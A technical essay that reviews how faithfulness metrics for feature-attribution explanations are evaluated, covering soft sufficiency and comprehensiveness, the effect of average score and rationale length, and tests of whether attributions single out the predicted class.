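Zhao and Aletras conclude that no single rationale length is best for these metrics, and they cite *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) as earlier evidence of the same difficulty. They recommend first using the scores of all the tokens to find the most faithful attribution, and then choosing how many tokens to display based only on what is convenient for the reader. For example, a lawyer may want a ten-word rationale even if the metric discriminates best at three words.

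Averaging the metric over lengths protects against a bad choice of length better than the toy table suggests. For a 20-token text, the usual lengths of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% give k = 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, if the software rounds up. The perfect attribution passes at the last three and averages 0.6. A random attribution can equal this only if its top two tokens are both informative, which happens in 1.6% of cases. The win rate for the average is therefore 0.98, as high as at the best single length, even though two of the five comparisons are useless and one is weak.

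This works because the uninformative lengths produce exact ties and add nothing to the average. In real data they add noise, which can outweigh the difference at the useful lengths. The average also depends on which lengths it includes. In their 2024 comparison of monolingual and multilingual models, Zhao and Aletras dropped the two shortest lengths and used only 10, 20 and 50%. The 50% length, where chance overlap is greatest, therefore made up a third of the average instead of a fifth.

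The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* averages over every possible k. It also adjusts for explanations that use different units, such as single tokens or pairs of interacting phrases. The top three phrase pairs cover far more text than the top three tokens, so at equal k the phrase explanation would remove more words and tend to look more comprehensive. The thesis therefore gives every type of explanation the same number of distinct tokens for a given text and k, using the number that its span-based explanations cover.

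### Masking part of every token

The remedy that Zhao and Aletras propose, the soft metrics, does away with rationales and masks part of every token's embedding instead. For a token with embedding $x_i$ and score $a_i$, the masked embedding is

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

where $e_i$ is a list of zeros and ones as long as the embedding, each entry being 1 with probability $q_i$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Soft sufficiency sets $q_i = a_i$, so important tokens stay mostly intact. Soft comprehensiveness sets $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so important tokens lose the most.

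Take the token "dull" with an invented score of 0.75 and an embedding of only eight numbers:

$$(0.4,\ -1.2,\ 0.7,\ 0.1,\ -0.5,\ 0.9,\ 0.3,\ -0.8)$$

For soft sufficiency, each number survives with probability 0.75, so about six of the eight remain. One draw might give

$$(0.4,\ -1.2,\ 0,\ 0.1,\ -0.5,\ 0.9,\ 0,\ -0.8)$$

Soft comprehensiveness keeps each value with probability 0.25, so a draw might leave only 0.7 and −0.8. It masks every other token in the same way, according to that token's own score, and then runs the classifier on the masked text.

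Write $x^{\text{keep}}$ and $x^{\text{drop}}$ for the two masked texts. With $d_0$ again the drop in probability from the full input to an empty one, the formulas are those of the normalised hard metrics with the masked texts put in:

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x^{\text{keep}})\big)}{d_0}$$

$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x^{\text{drop}})\big)}{d_0}$$

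Suppose the model's probability is 0.90 with the full text, 0.50 with an empty text, 0.84 with the text masked for sufficiency, and 0.58 with the text masked for comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency is then 1 − (0.90 − 0.84)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.85, and soft comprehensiveness is (0.90 − 0.58)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Zhao and Aletras expected the metrics to use the size of every score, and the masked text to resemble the training data more than text with whole words missing. The masking is a form of dropout, a common training technique that sets random numbers inside a network to zero. They also tried adding random noise to the embeddings and altering the model's attention in proportion to the scores, but dropout worked better.

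### The results, and two swapped names

Soft comprehensiveness had an average diagnosticity of 0.529 and soft sufficiency 0.462, compared with 0.394 and 0.349 for the hard versions. The differences are statistically significant but vary widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, hard | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, hard | Sufficiency, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
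| Evidence Inference | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| AG News | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |

The paper's text lists the exceptions as soft comprehensiveness on AG News and soft sufficiency on MultiRC. In its table, however, the soft metrics did much better in both of those cases, and the exceptions are soft *sufficiency* on AG News and soft *comprehensiveness* on MultiRC. The detailed scores in the appendix match the table, so the text almost certainly swaps the two names. The preprint and the published version both contain this error.

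Zhao and Aletras report that the soft metrics scored higher in 16 of 18 comparisons. These comparisons use averages by attribution method and by dataset, so the same results are counted twice. The appendix breaks the results down into 20 combinations of dataset and method for each of the two metrics. In these 40 comparisons, the soft version scored higher in 28, lower in 11 and the same in one. On MultiRC, soft comprehensiveness scored lower for all five methods.

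They also describe the soft metrics as more robust because their diagnosticity varies less. The standard deviation for comprehensiveness does fall across attribution methods, from 0.025 to 0.017, but it rises across datasets, from 0.046 to 0.111. It would therefore be harder to predict how well the soft metric will work on a new dataset.

### Length returns as the average score

The soft metrics have no rationale length to choose, but the amount of text that they mask still varies. The expected share of the input that survives in soft sufficiency is the average of the scores,

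$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Soft comprehensiveness removes the same share. A higher average thus helps an attribution on both metrics, since one mask leaves more of the text and the other destroys more of it. Hard metrics at least give both explanations in a pair the same number of tokens.

The toy text can illustrate the problem. Suppose the classifier's confidence depends only on how much of the three informative embeddings survives.

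| Attribution | Average score | Informative part left after soft keeping | Informative part left after soft removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.90 for informative tokens, 0.05 for the rest | 0.18 | 90% | 10% |
| The same scores divided by three | 0.06 | 30% | 70% |
| Random scores between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.95 for every token | 0.95 | 95% | 5% |

A good attribution should have a high value in the third column and a low value in the fourth. Dividing the correct scores by three preserves their order and proportions, but the attribution then does worse than random scores on both metrics. The attribution that gives every token 0.95 does best on both, even though it doesn't distinguish between tokens.

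Scores must be rescaled because the formula needs values between 0 and 1, and gradient-based scores can be negative or above 1. Attention weights sum to 1, so they average less than 0.003 on a 363-token abstract, and without rescaling soft sufficiency would erase almost everything. The printed formulas don't specify how to rescale, although the choice can determine the result.

The softball report, one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, may show this problem. Its integrated-gradients attribution, whose scores they describe as nearly equal, reached 0.962 for soft sufficiency and 0.997 for soft comprehensiveness. If the scores were nearly equal, both masks treated all the tokens nearly alike, so the attribution can't have reached these values by singling out the right tokens. Uniformly high attribution scores would produce the same values, but Zhao and Aletras don't report the average scores,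 so this explanation is a guess.

However, the average score can't fully explain the results on AG News, because it affects both soft metrics in the same direction. On that dataset, soft comprehensiveness had its highest diagnosticity and soft sufficiency its lowest. Zhao and Aletras suggest that a large training set made the classifier more sensitive to task-specific words, but they did not test this.

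### Soft metrics on generative language models

Later researchers have mostly used the soft metrics to rank attribution methods for models that generate text. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted them for this purpose. A generative model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and the probability of one particular token often collapses to almost nothing after any masking. They therefore compare the whole distribution over the vocabulary before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

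$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\big(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{p'_j}\big)^2}$$

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. It replaces the fall in probability in both formulas, and the distance between the distributions for the full and empty inputs replaces $d_0$.

Zhao and Shan tested eight attribution methods on six models from the GPT and OPT families. They reported the logarithm of the ratio between each method's score and the score of random attributions, so a value below zero is worse than random. Across three tasks, the seven existing methods averaged below zero for soft sufficiency in 13 of 21 cases. Their own method, ReAGent, which replaces tokens with substitutes proposed by another language model and records the effect, was above zero on every task. On a task where the model must recall a related word, such as "Tokyo"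 after "Japan", ReAGent reached 5.40 for soft comprehensiveness, compared with 1.87 for the next best method.

With soft metrics, dividing by the random score does not remove the effect of a method's average attribution score. Uniform random scores mask half of the input, while each method masks a share that depends on its average score. Dividing every method's result by the same random score therefore leaves their ranking unchanged. With hard metrics, the random rationale has as many tokens as the real one, so the ratio compares rationales of equal length.

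Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) add soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency together in *Noiser*. They tested ten methods on six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and their own method, which adds limited noise to each embedding, came first on average in all three tasks. Adding the two metrics doubles the advantage of an attribution with high scores and hides any conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their word-recall results also need checking, because eight of the nine comparison methods have identical scores, to four decimal places, for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, which looks like a copying error.

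*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports soft comprehensiveness scores of 10.3 and 9.2 for its method on two tasks with the model GPT-J, more than twice those of ReAGent. It takes the low or negative soft sufficiency of integrated gradients and attention as a sign of unfaithful attributions. But these methods often give high scores to only a few tokens, and the low scores on the rest would also reduce soft sufficiency by erasing most of the text.

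### Holding the amount fixed

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured how much the amounts differ. (Antoni Chan is not the Chan of the diagnosticity paper.) The table shows the original soft metrics on IMDB film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Value zeroing blanks out one token's representation at a time. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

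| Attribution | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Saliency map | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

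Huang and Chan attribute the results on both metrics to how many words are kept or removed, but their table clearly supports this only for soft sufficiency. On that metric, random scores came second, ahead of six real methods, and the ranking follows the number of words kept fairly closely. On soft comprehensiveness, random scores removed the most words but scored no better than the rest.

Their solution is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

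$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09 average 0.41. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The order of the tokens stays the same, and every attribution now keeps the same expected amount. An attribution that gives all tokens 0.95 loses its advantage because all its scores become $\pi$. However, zero to any positive power is still zero, so an attribution with zeros for half its tokens can't reach a target above 0.5.

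Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, average the results of 15 random masks at each target, and use the area under the curve as the score. Repeating the masks is a useful precaution because results can vary widely between them. For the random attribution on the softball report, both of Zhao and Aletras's masks kept half the input on average, but one produced 68.5% of the possible drop in confidence and the other 0.3%.

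When the amount of text kept was fixed, random scores dropped from second place to last on sufficiency for the same film reviews. They also ranked last on average across five datasets, both for Llama and for a Mistral model of similar size. This is good evidence that they had ranked well earlier because of the amount of text kept.

On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat the saliency map and input times gradient on average with one of the two smaller models, and beat three of seven real methods with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Grad-ELLM came first on this metric with both smaller models, but with one of them it would be fourth without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the scores were several times higher than on the other datasets. Huang and Chan also chose how many model layers Grad-ELLM uses, separately for each dataset and model, based on its results on these same metrics.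 This gives it an advantage over methods with default settings.

ReAGent did much worse in Huang and Chan's study than in Zhao and Shan's. It had the lowest average controlled sufficiency of the real methods with both models. Fixing the amount may be the reason, but Huang and Chan also limited ReAGent to 32 steps, where Zhao and Shan allowed 3,000, and used different models.

Real methods did better than random scores only when the target $\pi$ was above about one half. In the toy model, a perfect attribution gains most when the rationale is short, so something must differ in real language models. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or that the attributions may rank the wrong tokens highest. In the first case, the stage of too little evidence, which ends at two tokens in the toy model, would extend to half of the text. They also acknowledge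 that a partly masked embedding may still be unlike any input the model gets from ordinary text.

Huang and Chan compare average scores and do not compute diagnosticity, so it is unknown whether their version would score the real attribution above the random one more often than the original soft metrics do. A golden set could test this. Making its random attributions by shuffling the real attribution's scores among the tokens, instead of drawing new scores, would also remove the problem for the original metrics. Both attributions in a pair would then mask the same expected amount, so a soft metric could reliably score the real one higher only if the real one's high scores were on the right tokens.

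## Whether an attribution singles out the predicted class

Beating random scores suggests that an attribution identifies words that affect the classifier, but not that it distinguishes words supporting the predicted class from words supporting another. An attribution is class-specific if its scores for the predicted class differ from its scores for another class in the right direction, so that a word favouring the predicted class ranks higher in the attribution for that class than in the attribution for the other.

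Chan and colleagues' definition of diagnosticity doesn't cover whether an attribution singles out the predicted class. Each golden-set pair compares a real attribution with random scores, never with an attribution for a different class. A metric could therefore have high diagnosticity on attributions that would have been identical if computed for the opposite class.

The term "diagnosticity" can be confusing, because in everyday use a symptom is diagnostic of a disease if it points to that disease and not to others. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study of whether explanations help people, comes close to this sense when it compares the images of two classes within "diagnostic regions". In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) call their criteria for examining attribution methods "diagnostic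 properties", and one of these criteria involves comparing classes. Both papers use only the adjective, whereas Zaman and Srivastava use the noun and keep its original pairwise meaning.

### Equal lengths, opposite directions

With two classes, some attributions can't be class-specific at all. The softmax function makes the two probabilities sum to 1 for every input, so any change in the input that raises one must lower the other by the same amount. Their gradients are therefore exact opposites:

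$$p_+ + p_- = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla p_+ = -\nabla p_- \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert\nabla p_+\rVert = \lVert\nabla p_-\rVert$$

When there are only two classes, the gradients of their probabilities are opposite, so a saliency map that scores each token by gradient length gives the same scores for both classes. The length version of integrated gradients does too, because it adds up these opposite gradients along the same path. These two methods supply about a third of the real attributions in Chan and colleagues' golden sets, and two of the three datasets, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and IMDB, have only two classes. AG News has more classes, and their gradients still sum to zero, but the lengths can differ.

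In an invented example, a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings labels the review "brilliant acting, boring plot" positive with probability 0.70.

| | brilliant | acting | boring | plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the positive probability | (0.40, 0.30) | (0.04, −0.03) | (−0.32, −0.24) | (0.06, −0.08) |
| Gradient of the negative probability | (−0.40, −0.30) | (−0.04, 0.03) | (0.32, 0.24) | (−0.06, 0.08) |
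| Length, for either class | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mean, for the positive class | 0.35 | 0.005 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Mean, for the negative class | −0.35 | −0.005 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Positive probability without the word | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Ranking the words by vector length puts "brilliant" first and "boring" second for both classes. If we rank them by mean instead, "brilliant" comes first and "boring" last for the positive class, and the two swap places for the negative class.

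The length attribution still does well against random scores. Its one-word rationale is "brilliant", and removing that word lowers the positive probability by 0.55. A random attribution selects one of the other three words three times out of four, and each of those has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 or less. The length attribution therefore has higher comprehensiveness in 75% of pairs and ties in the rest. As an explanation of the negative class, the same attribution would be the worst possible, because removing "brilliant" raises the negative probability from 0.30 to 0.85.

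Comprehensiveness does take class into account, since it measures the drop in the predicted class's probability. When the rationale has two words, the length attribution adds "boring". If removing both words leaves a positive probability of 0.59, the attribution's comprehensiveness falls to 0.11, and a random pair of "brilliant" and either neutral word would score higher. Comprehensiveness can therefore penalise some attributions that mix up the classes, but a comparison with random scores only tests whether they do better than noise.

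### Changing the class to be explained

The most direct way to test whether an attribution is class-specific is to compute it for two different classes on the same input and compare the results. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) did this for image classifiers in *When Explanations Lie*. For each of 200 images, they computed one heat map for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen class, then measured the similarity between the two on a scale where 1 means identical.

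The study focused mainly on methods that send a relevance score back through the network, layer by layer, using special rules in place of the ordinary gradient. Most of these methods produced almost the same map for both classes, with a similarity very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. For one picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

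Sixt and colleagues trace this to the arithmetic. Several of the rules keep only positive contributions, so passing relevance back through a layer means multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, with some exceptions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another. A tiny invented example has two classes and two pixels:

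$$\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Choosing a class means choosing which column to read. In both columns, the first pixel gets twice as much relevance as the second. The columns differ only in scale, and that difference disappears when the software normalises the map for display. DeepLift was the only method in this family to pass. Its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLift failed too.

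They also suggest two reasons why few people had noticed. Nobody has a correct heat map to compare with, so people can easily blame the network for a strange one. The standard image collections label only one object per picture, so a map that outlines that object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain.

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) reaches the same condition through a more general analysis. It describes an explanation method by a set of singular values, which indicate how many independent directions the explanations can vary in. If all but the largest are zero, the explanations for any two outputs are rescaled copies of each other. The paper treats sensitivity to the output as a quality separate from stability, and a method has to balance the two.

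According to Sixt and colleagues, this fault does not affect methods that use the ordinary gradient. Nor does it affect Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds its heat map from the activations of a late layer in the network. But other faults can have a similar effect. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the maps for a network's most probable and second most probable classes. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured the share of these pixels that the two maps had in common. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. They drew 1,000 images for each network and kept those that it classified correctly. The table gives the results on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, for Grad-CAM, four of its relatives and their own method, CASE.

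| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The five existing methods passed in 10 of 20 cases. Whether a method passed also depended on the layer it used. On DenseNet, all of them passed with the last convolutional layer, but only Score-CAM and CASE still passed with the normalisation layer that follows it.

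CASE starts from the gradient $g$ of the class to be explained and the average gradient $\bar g$ of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. It then subtracts the part of $g$ that points in the same direction as $\bar g$:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{\langle g, \bar g\rangle}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

Removing what the classes share necessarily makes their maps overlap less, so CASE's good results on this test partly follow from the method's design. The test is also quite lenient, since two random maps would share about 5% of their top pixels and pass easily, although neither explains anything. Class-specific maps must differ between classes, but the test doesn't check that they differ in the right direction.

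### Documents with sentences from several classes

To test whether an attribution singles out the predicted class, we need an input in which we know roughly where the evidence for each class is. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, made such inputs by shuffling the sentences of a test set and joining them ten at a time. A hybrid review might contain six sentences from positive reviews and four from negative ones. If the classifier classifies it as positive, the word with the highest attribution score should come from one of the six. If it does, the attribution counts as a hit, and the attribution method's accuracy is the share of documents with a hit.

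They used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, with two classes, and posts from 20 newsgroups, with one class per group. They trained five neural networks on each dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over the five networks. LIMSSE, their version of LIME, runs the classifier on short stretches of the text.

| Attribution | Yelp | 20 newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the probability, length | 0.57–0.74 | 0.26–0.70 |
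| Gradient of the probability, times embedding | 0.79–0.95 | 0.59–0.81 |
| Integrated gradients of the probability, length | 0.70–0.77 | 0.23–0.81 |
| Integrated gradients of the probability, times embedding | 0.84–0.96 | 0.62–0.89 |
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 |

A random word does well on Yelp because most of the text usually comes from the predicted class. Gradient length did about as well as a random word on three of the five networks, better on one, and 12 points worse on the fifth. Poerner and colleagues assume that gradient length does badly because it doesn't show whether a word is evidence for a class or against it. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding keeps the sign, and this version was far more accurate on every network.

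The two-class argument fits these results. On the newsgroups, where the gradients are no longer mirror images, gradient length beat the random word on all five networks, though only by 0.26 to 0.22 on one of them. But equal lengths can't fully explain the low scores on Yelp. Poerner and colleagues also used the gradient of the class score, the number that softmax turns into a probability. Its length can differ between two classes, yet it scored only 0.61 to 0.70. A length has no sign, so a strongly negative word can still come first in the explanation of a positive prediction.

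The hybrid test is easy to run and leaves sentences intact, so it avoids the broken texts that deletion produces. But its known answer is approximate because, as Poerner and colleagues acknowledge, a positive review can contain negative sentences and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. They argue that the accuracies are still good enough for comparing methods. The test also uses only the highest-scoring word in each document, so an attribution that ranks "brilliant" first and "boring" second would get full marks.

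### Predicting the model's confidence

Atanasova and colleagues use all the scores. They reason that when a classifier finds a clear sign of one class, the words involved should get high scores for that class and low ones for the others, and that the gap should be small when the classifier is unsure. For two classes, they add up the gap over the tokens:

$$SD = \sum_j \big(a_{j,k} - a_{j,\text{other}}\big)$$

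where $a_{j,k}$ is the score of token $j$ for the predicted class $k$. They call this the saliency distance. With more classes, they use the largest, smallest and average differences. A logistic regression then tries to predict the classifier's confidence from the distance, and a smaller average error means a better attribution method. They call the property confidence indication.

In the invented review, the mean scores sum to 0.065 for the positive class and −0.065 for the negative class, so the saliency distance is 0.13. The length scores give a distance of zero here and would do so for every other two-class text, so the regression could only predict the same confidence each time.

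Atanasova and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three datasets: film reviews, tweets, and pairs of sentences in which the second may follow from the first or contradict it. The methods that best predicted the model's confidence were LIME, occlusion (which blanks out one token at a time) and a sampling method for Shapley values, the kind of score behind SHAP. The researchers expected this because all three compute their scores from changes in the model's confidence.

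The link is especially close for Shapley values, which by construction add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a blank one. If the output for a blank text is always about the same, the sum nearly reveals the model's confidence, whether or not the individual scores are useful to a reader.

Another weakness of the sum as a test of class-specificity is that it doesn't depend on which token got which score. Swapping the scores of "brilliant" and "plot" in both attributions would leave the saliency distance at 0.13. Confidence indication can therefore show that an attribution contains no information about the class, as with gradient length, but it can't show that the right words carry that information.

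Across all the properties, including faithfulness and agreement with human annotators, the length versions of the gradient methods usually did better than the mean versions. On the sentence pairs with BERT, for instance, input times gradient averaged 0.796 with lengths and 0.364 with means. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging over so many dimensions smooths out the differences between tokens. Switching from length to mean to see which class a word supports therefore usually lowers the overall score. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding and adding up the products, as in Poerner and colleagues' test, also keeps the sign.

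### Why this answer and not that one

Contrastive attributions explain why a model gave one output, the target, instead of a particular alternative, the foil. Yin and Neubig (2022) developed them for models that predict the next word in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. An ordinary attribution for such a model has to cover everything that made the word suitable, from its grammar to its meaning.

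Their example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Input times gradient usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but it would fit "crying" or "walking" equally well. The contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

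Yin and Neubig adapted three methods. In the simplest, which erases one token at a time, the score of token $i$ is

$$\big(q_t(x) - q_t(x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q_f(x) - q_f(x_{\neg i})\big)$$

where $q_t$ and $q_f$ are the model's outputs for the target and the foil, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token $i$ blanked out. A word that supports both equally scores zero. The other two methods take the gradient of $q_t - q_f$ and either multiply it by the embedding or measure its length. The length version brings back the earlier problem, because exchanging the target and the foil only reverses the gradient. It shows which words matter to the choice between them but not which one each word favours. Yin and Neubig left it out of their user study partly for this reason.

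Contrast adds information to a signed attribution only when there are at least three possible outputs. With two classes, removing "brilliant" lowers the probability of the positive class by 0.55 and raises that of the negative class by 0.55, so the contrastive score is 1.10, double the ordinary one.

To test the explanations, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 such patterns and two language models, contrastive explanations generally gave more weight to the deciding word than ordinary ones did, and the advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction. Ordinary explanations did not always beat random scores. The deciding words come from rules of grammar, but a model may choose the right form for another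 reason, so the test partly measures plausibility.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had considered more likely. With no explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time. Making the explanations contrastive raised their accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% for input times gradient and from 63.1% to 64.6% for erasure. Yin and Neubig report that both gains are statistically significant after allowing for differences between students and between word pairs. But the gains amount to 13 and 12 more correct answers out of 800, and comparing the percentages alone would not rule out chance. The students' opinions changed more, and they called 65% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 47% of the ordinary ones.

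A language model has tens of thousands of possible foils, and each gives a different explanation. Yin and Neubig grouped the foils by the evidence that separated them from the target, and found that foils with similar grammar often fell into the same group. When the target was "he", for example, one group consisted of "she", "her" and other feminine pronouns. A few well-chosen foils may therefore be enough, but the person asking still has to choose them.

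### Evidence that several classes share

All these tests reward attributions that differ between classes, but faithful attributions for two classes should sometimes be similar. A picture of a terrier contains fur and a snout, which support both "terrier" and "poodle" and count against "airplane". If the network relied on them, a faithful attribution for either breed should include them. Williamson and colleagues allow for this in their definition, under which maps for unrelated classes should differ more than maps for related ones. However, their test compares the two most probable classes, which are often closely related.

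Invented figures show how shared evidence works. A topic classifier with four classes reads "The goalie signed for another season".

| Input | Hockey | Baseball | Space | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Without "season" | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Without "goalie" | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Removing "season" lowers the probability of both sports, and hockey remains 1.67 times as probable as baseball. The word is evidence for hockey, with a comprehensiveness of 0.15, and also for baseball. An attribution that left it out would miss part of what the classifier used. But "season" does not explain why the classifier chose hockey over baseball, which depends on "goalie". An attribution that includes "season" and one that omits it can both be faithful, because the first explains the probability of hockey and the second explains the choice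 of hockey over baseball.

The answer also depends on which classes are available. If we delete baseball from the list and rescale the other probabilities, hockey starts at 0.94. Removing "season" then lowers it by 0.32 and removing "goalie" by 0.22, so "season" becomes the more important word, although the text and the remaining class scores haven't changed. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) criticises attributions of softmax probabilities for this dependence on the set of labels and proposes explaining each class's own score instead. However, a word could then get a high attribution for every class without affecting the prediction, because adding the same amount to every class's score changes no probability. The difference between two class scores avoids both problems, because it equals $\log(p_t/p_f)$ and doesn't involve any other class.

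Williamson and colleagues' second experiment suggests that shared evidence matters in real networks. They blanked out the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured the drop in the network's confidence. On VGG, the drop was 0.132 for CASE, 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM, although CASE was the only one of the three to pass the overlap test on that network. They conclude that removing the regions unique to a class does not always damage the prediction most. They also list Grad-CAM++ among the methods with larger drops than CASE, but its drop in their table is smaller, at 0.102. On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE, so greater class-specificity need not make an explanation less faithful.

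The objection is much weaker when there are only two classes. No word can raise both probabilities, so if a signed attribution gives the same scores for "positive" and "negative", at least one explanation must be wrong. One can still defend gradient length as a measure of which words matter, without any claim about the class they support. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that the heat maps which hardly respond to changes in the network represent the input information used in the decision and are not scores of the inputs. On that reading, nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" could both be accurate, but neither would explain why the network predicted "cat".

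Even an attribution that is right about both classes may not help a person tell them apart. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* found that attributions became less useful to people as the regions highlighted for the two classes looked more alike. For example, two dog breeds may differ in the texture of the fur on their muzzles, but a heat map that correctly marks both muzzles doesn't show that the difference is in the texture.

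### Another class in place of random scores

The pairwise formula could measure class-specificity if an attribution for another class took the place of the random one. The following version is hypothetical. Let $a^k$ be a method's attribution for the predicted class $k$, and $a^j$ the same method's attribution for another class $j$. Treat both as explanations of $k$, and define

$$D_{\text{class}}(F) = P\big(a^k \succ_F a^j \mid a^k \succ a^j\big)$$

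In "brilliant acting, boring plot", the mean attribution for the positive class ranks "brilliant" highest and has a comprehensiveness of 0.55. The mean attribution for the negative class ranks "boring" highest and has a comprehensiveness of −0.25, so comprehensiveness is higher for the right attribution. The two length attributions are identical, so they would tie on any metric. A golden set for this purpose would therefore have to leave out methods that give both classes the same attribution.

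These pairs would not always be harder than random ones. With two classes and signed scores, the attribution for the other class reverses the original ranking, so its top word is the strongest evidence against the prediction. In the review, that word is "boring", which has the lowest comprehensiveness of all four words, so an attribution that ranks it first is easier to outscore than a random one. The hockey sentence gives a harder pair because the top word for baseball, "season", also supports hockey and has a comprehensiveness of 0.15, while a random attribution would often rank "the" or "for" first.

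The more evidence two classes share, the harder it is to say which attribution is more faithful. If the sentence were only "signed for another season", both attributions might rank "season" first, and neither would clearly explain "hockey" more faithfully. The doubt about each pair, ε, could then be large. Choosing a very different class, such as medicine, would make the order more certain but the comparison less demanding, so anyone publishing a score would need to state how they chose the other class.

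Running each comparison in both directions would not be enough to test the attribution for baseball, which would also need a comparison with random scores. The attribution for hockey should win when the metric follows the probability of hockey, and the attribution for baseball should win when it follows the probability of baseball. A method that produced a good attribution for hockey and noise for baseball would usually pass both comparisons. Removing "goalie" raises the probability of baseball from 0.36 to 0.72, so even a word with no effect has a higher comprehensiveness for baseball than "goalie" does.

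## Which criteria a good explanation must satisfy

An attribution can beat random scores without being class-specific, and even a class-specific attribution can be useless to its reader. Researchers disagree about which properties a good explanation needs, and even about whether faithfulness is a single property. This disagreement matters because the definition of diagnosticity assumes that one of two explanations is more faithful, without specifying what makes it so.

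### One property, measured well or badly

Chan and colleagues treat faithfulness as one property that all six of their metrics are meant to measure. That property is how accurately an attribution reflects the process by which a classifier reaches its prediction. If two metrics rank the same attributions in opposite orders, at least one of them must be wrong, so it makes sense to test the metrics and keep the best one.

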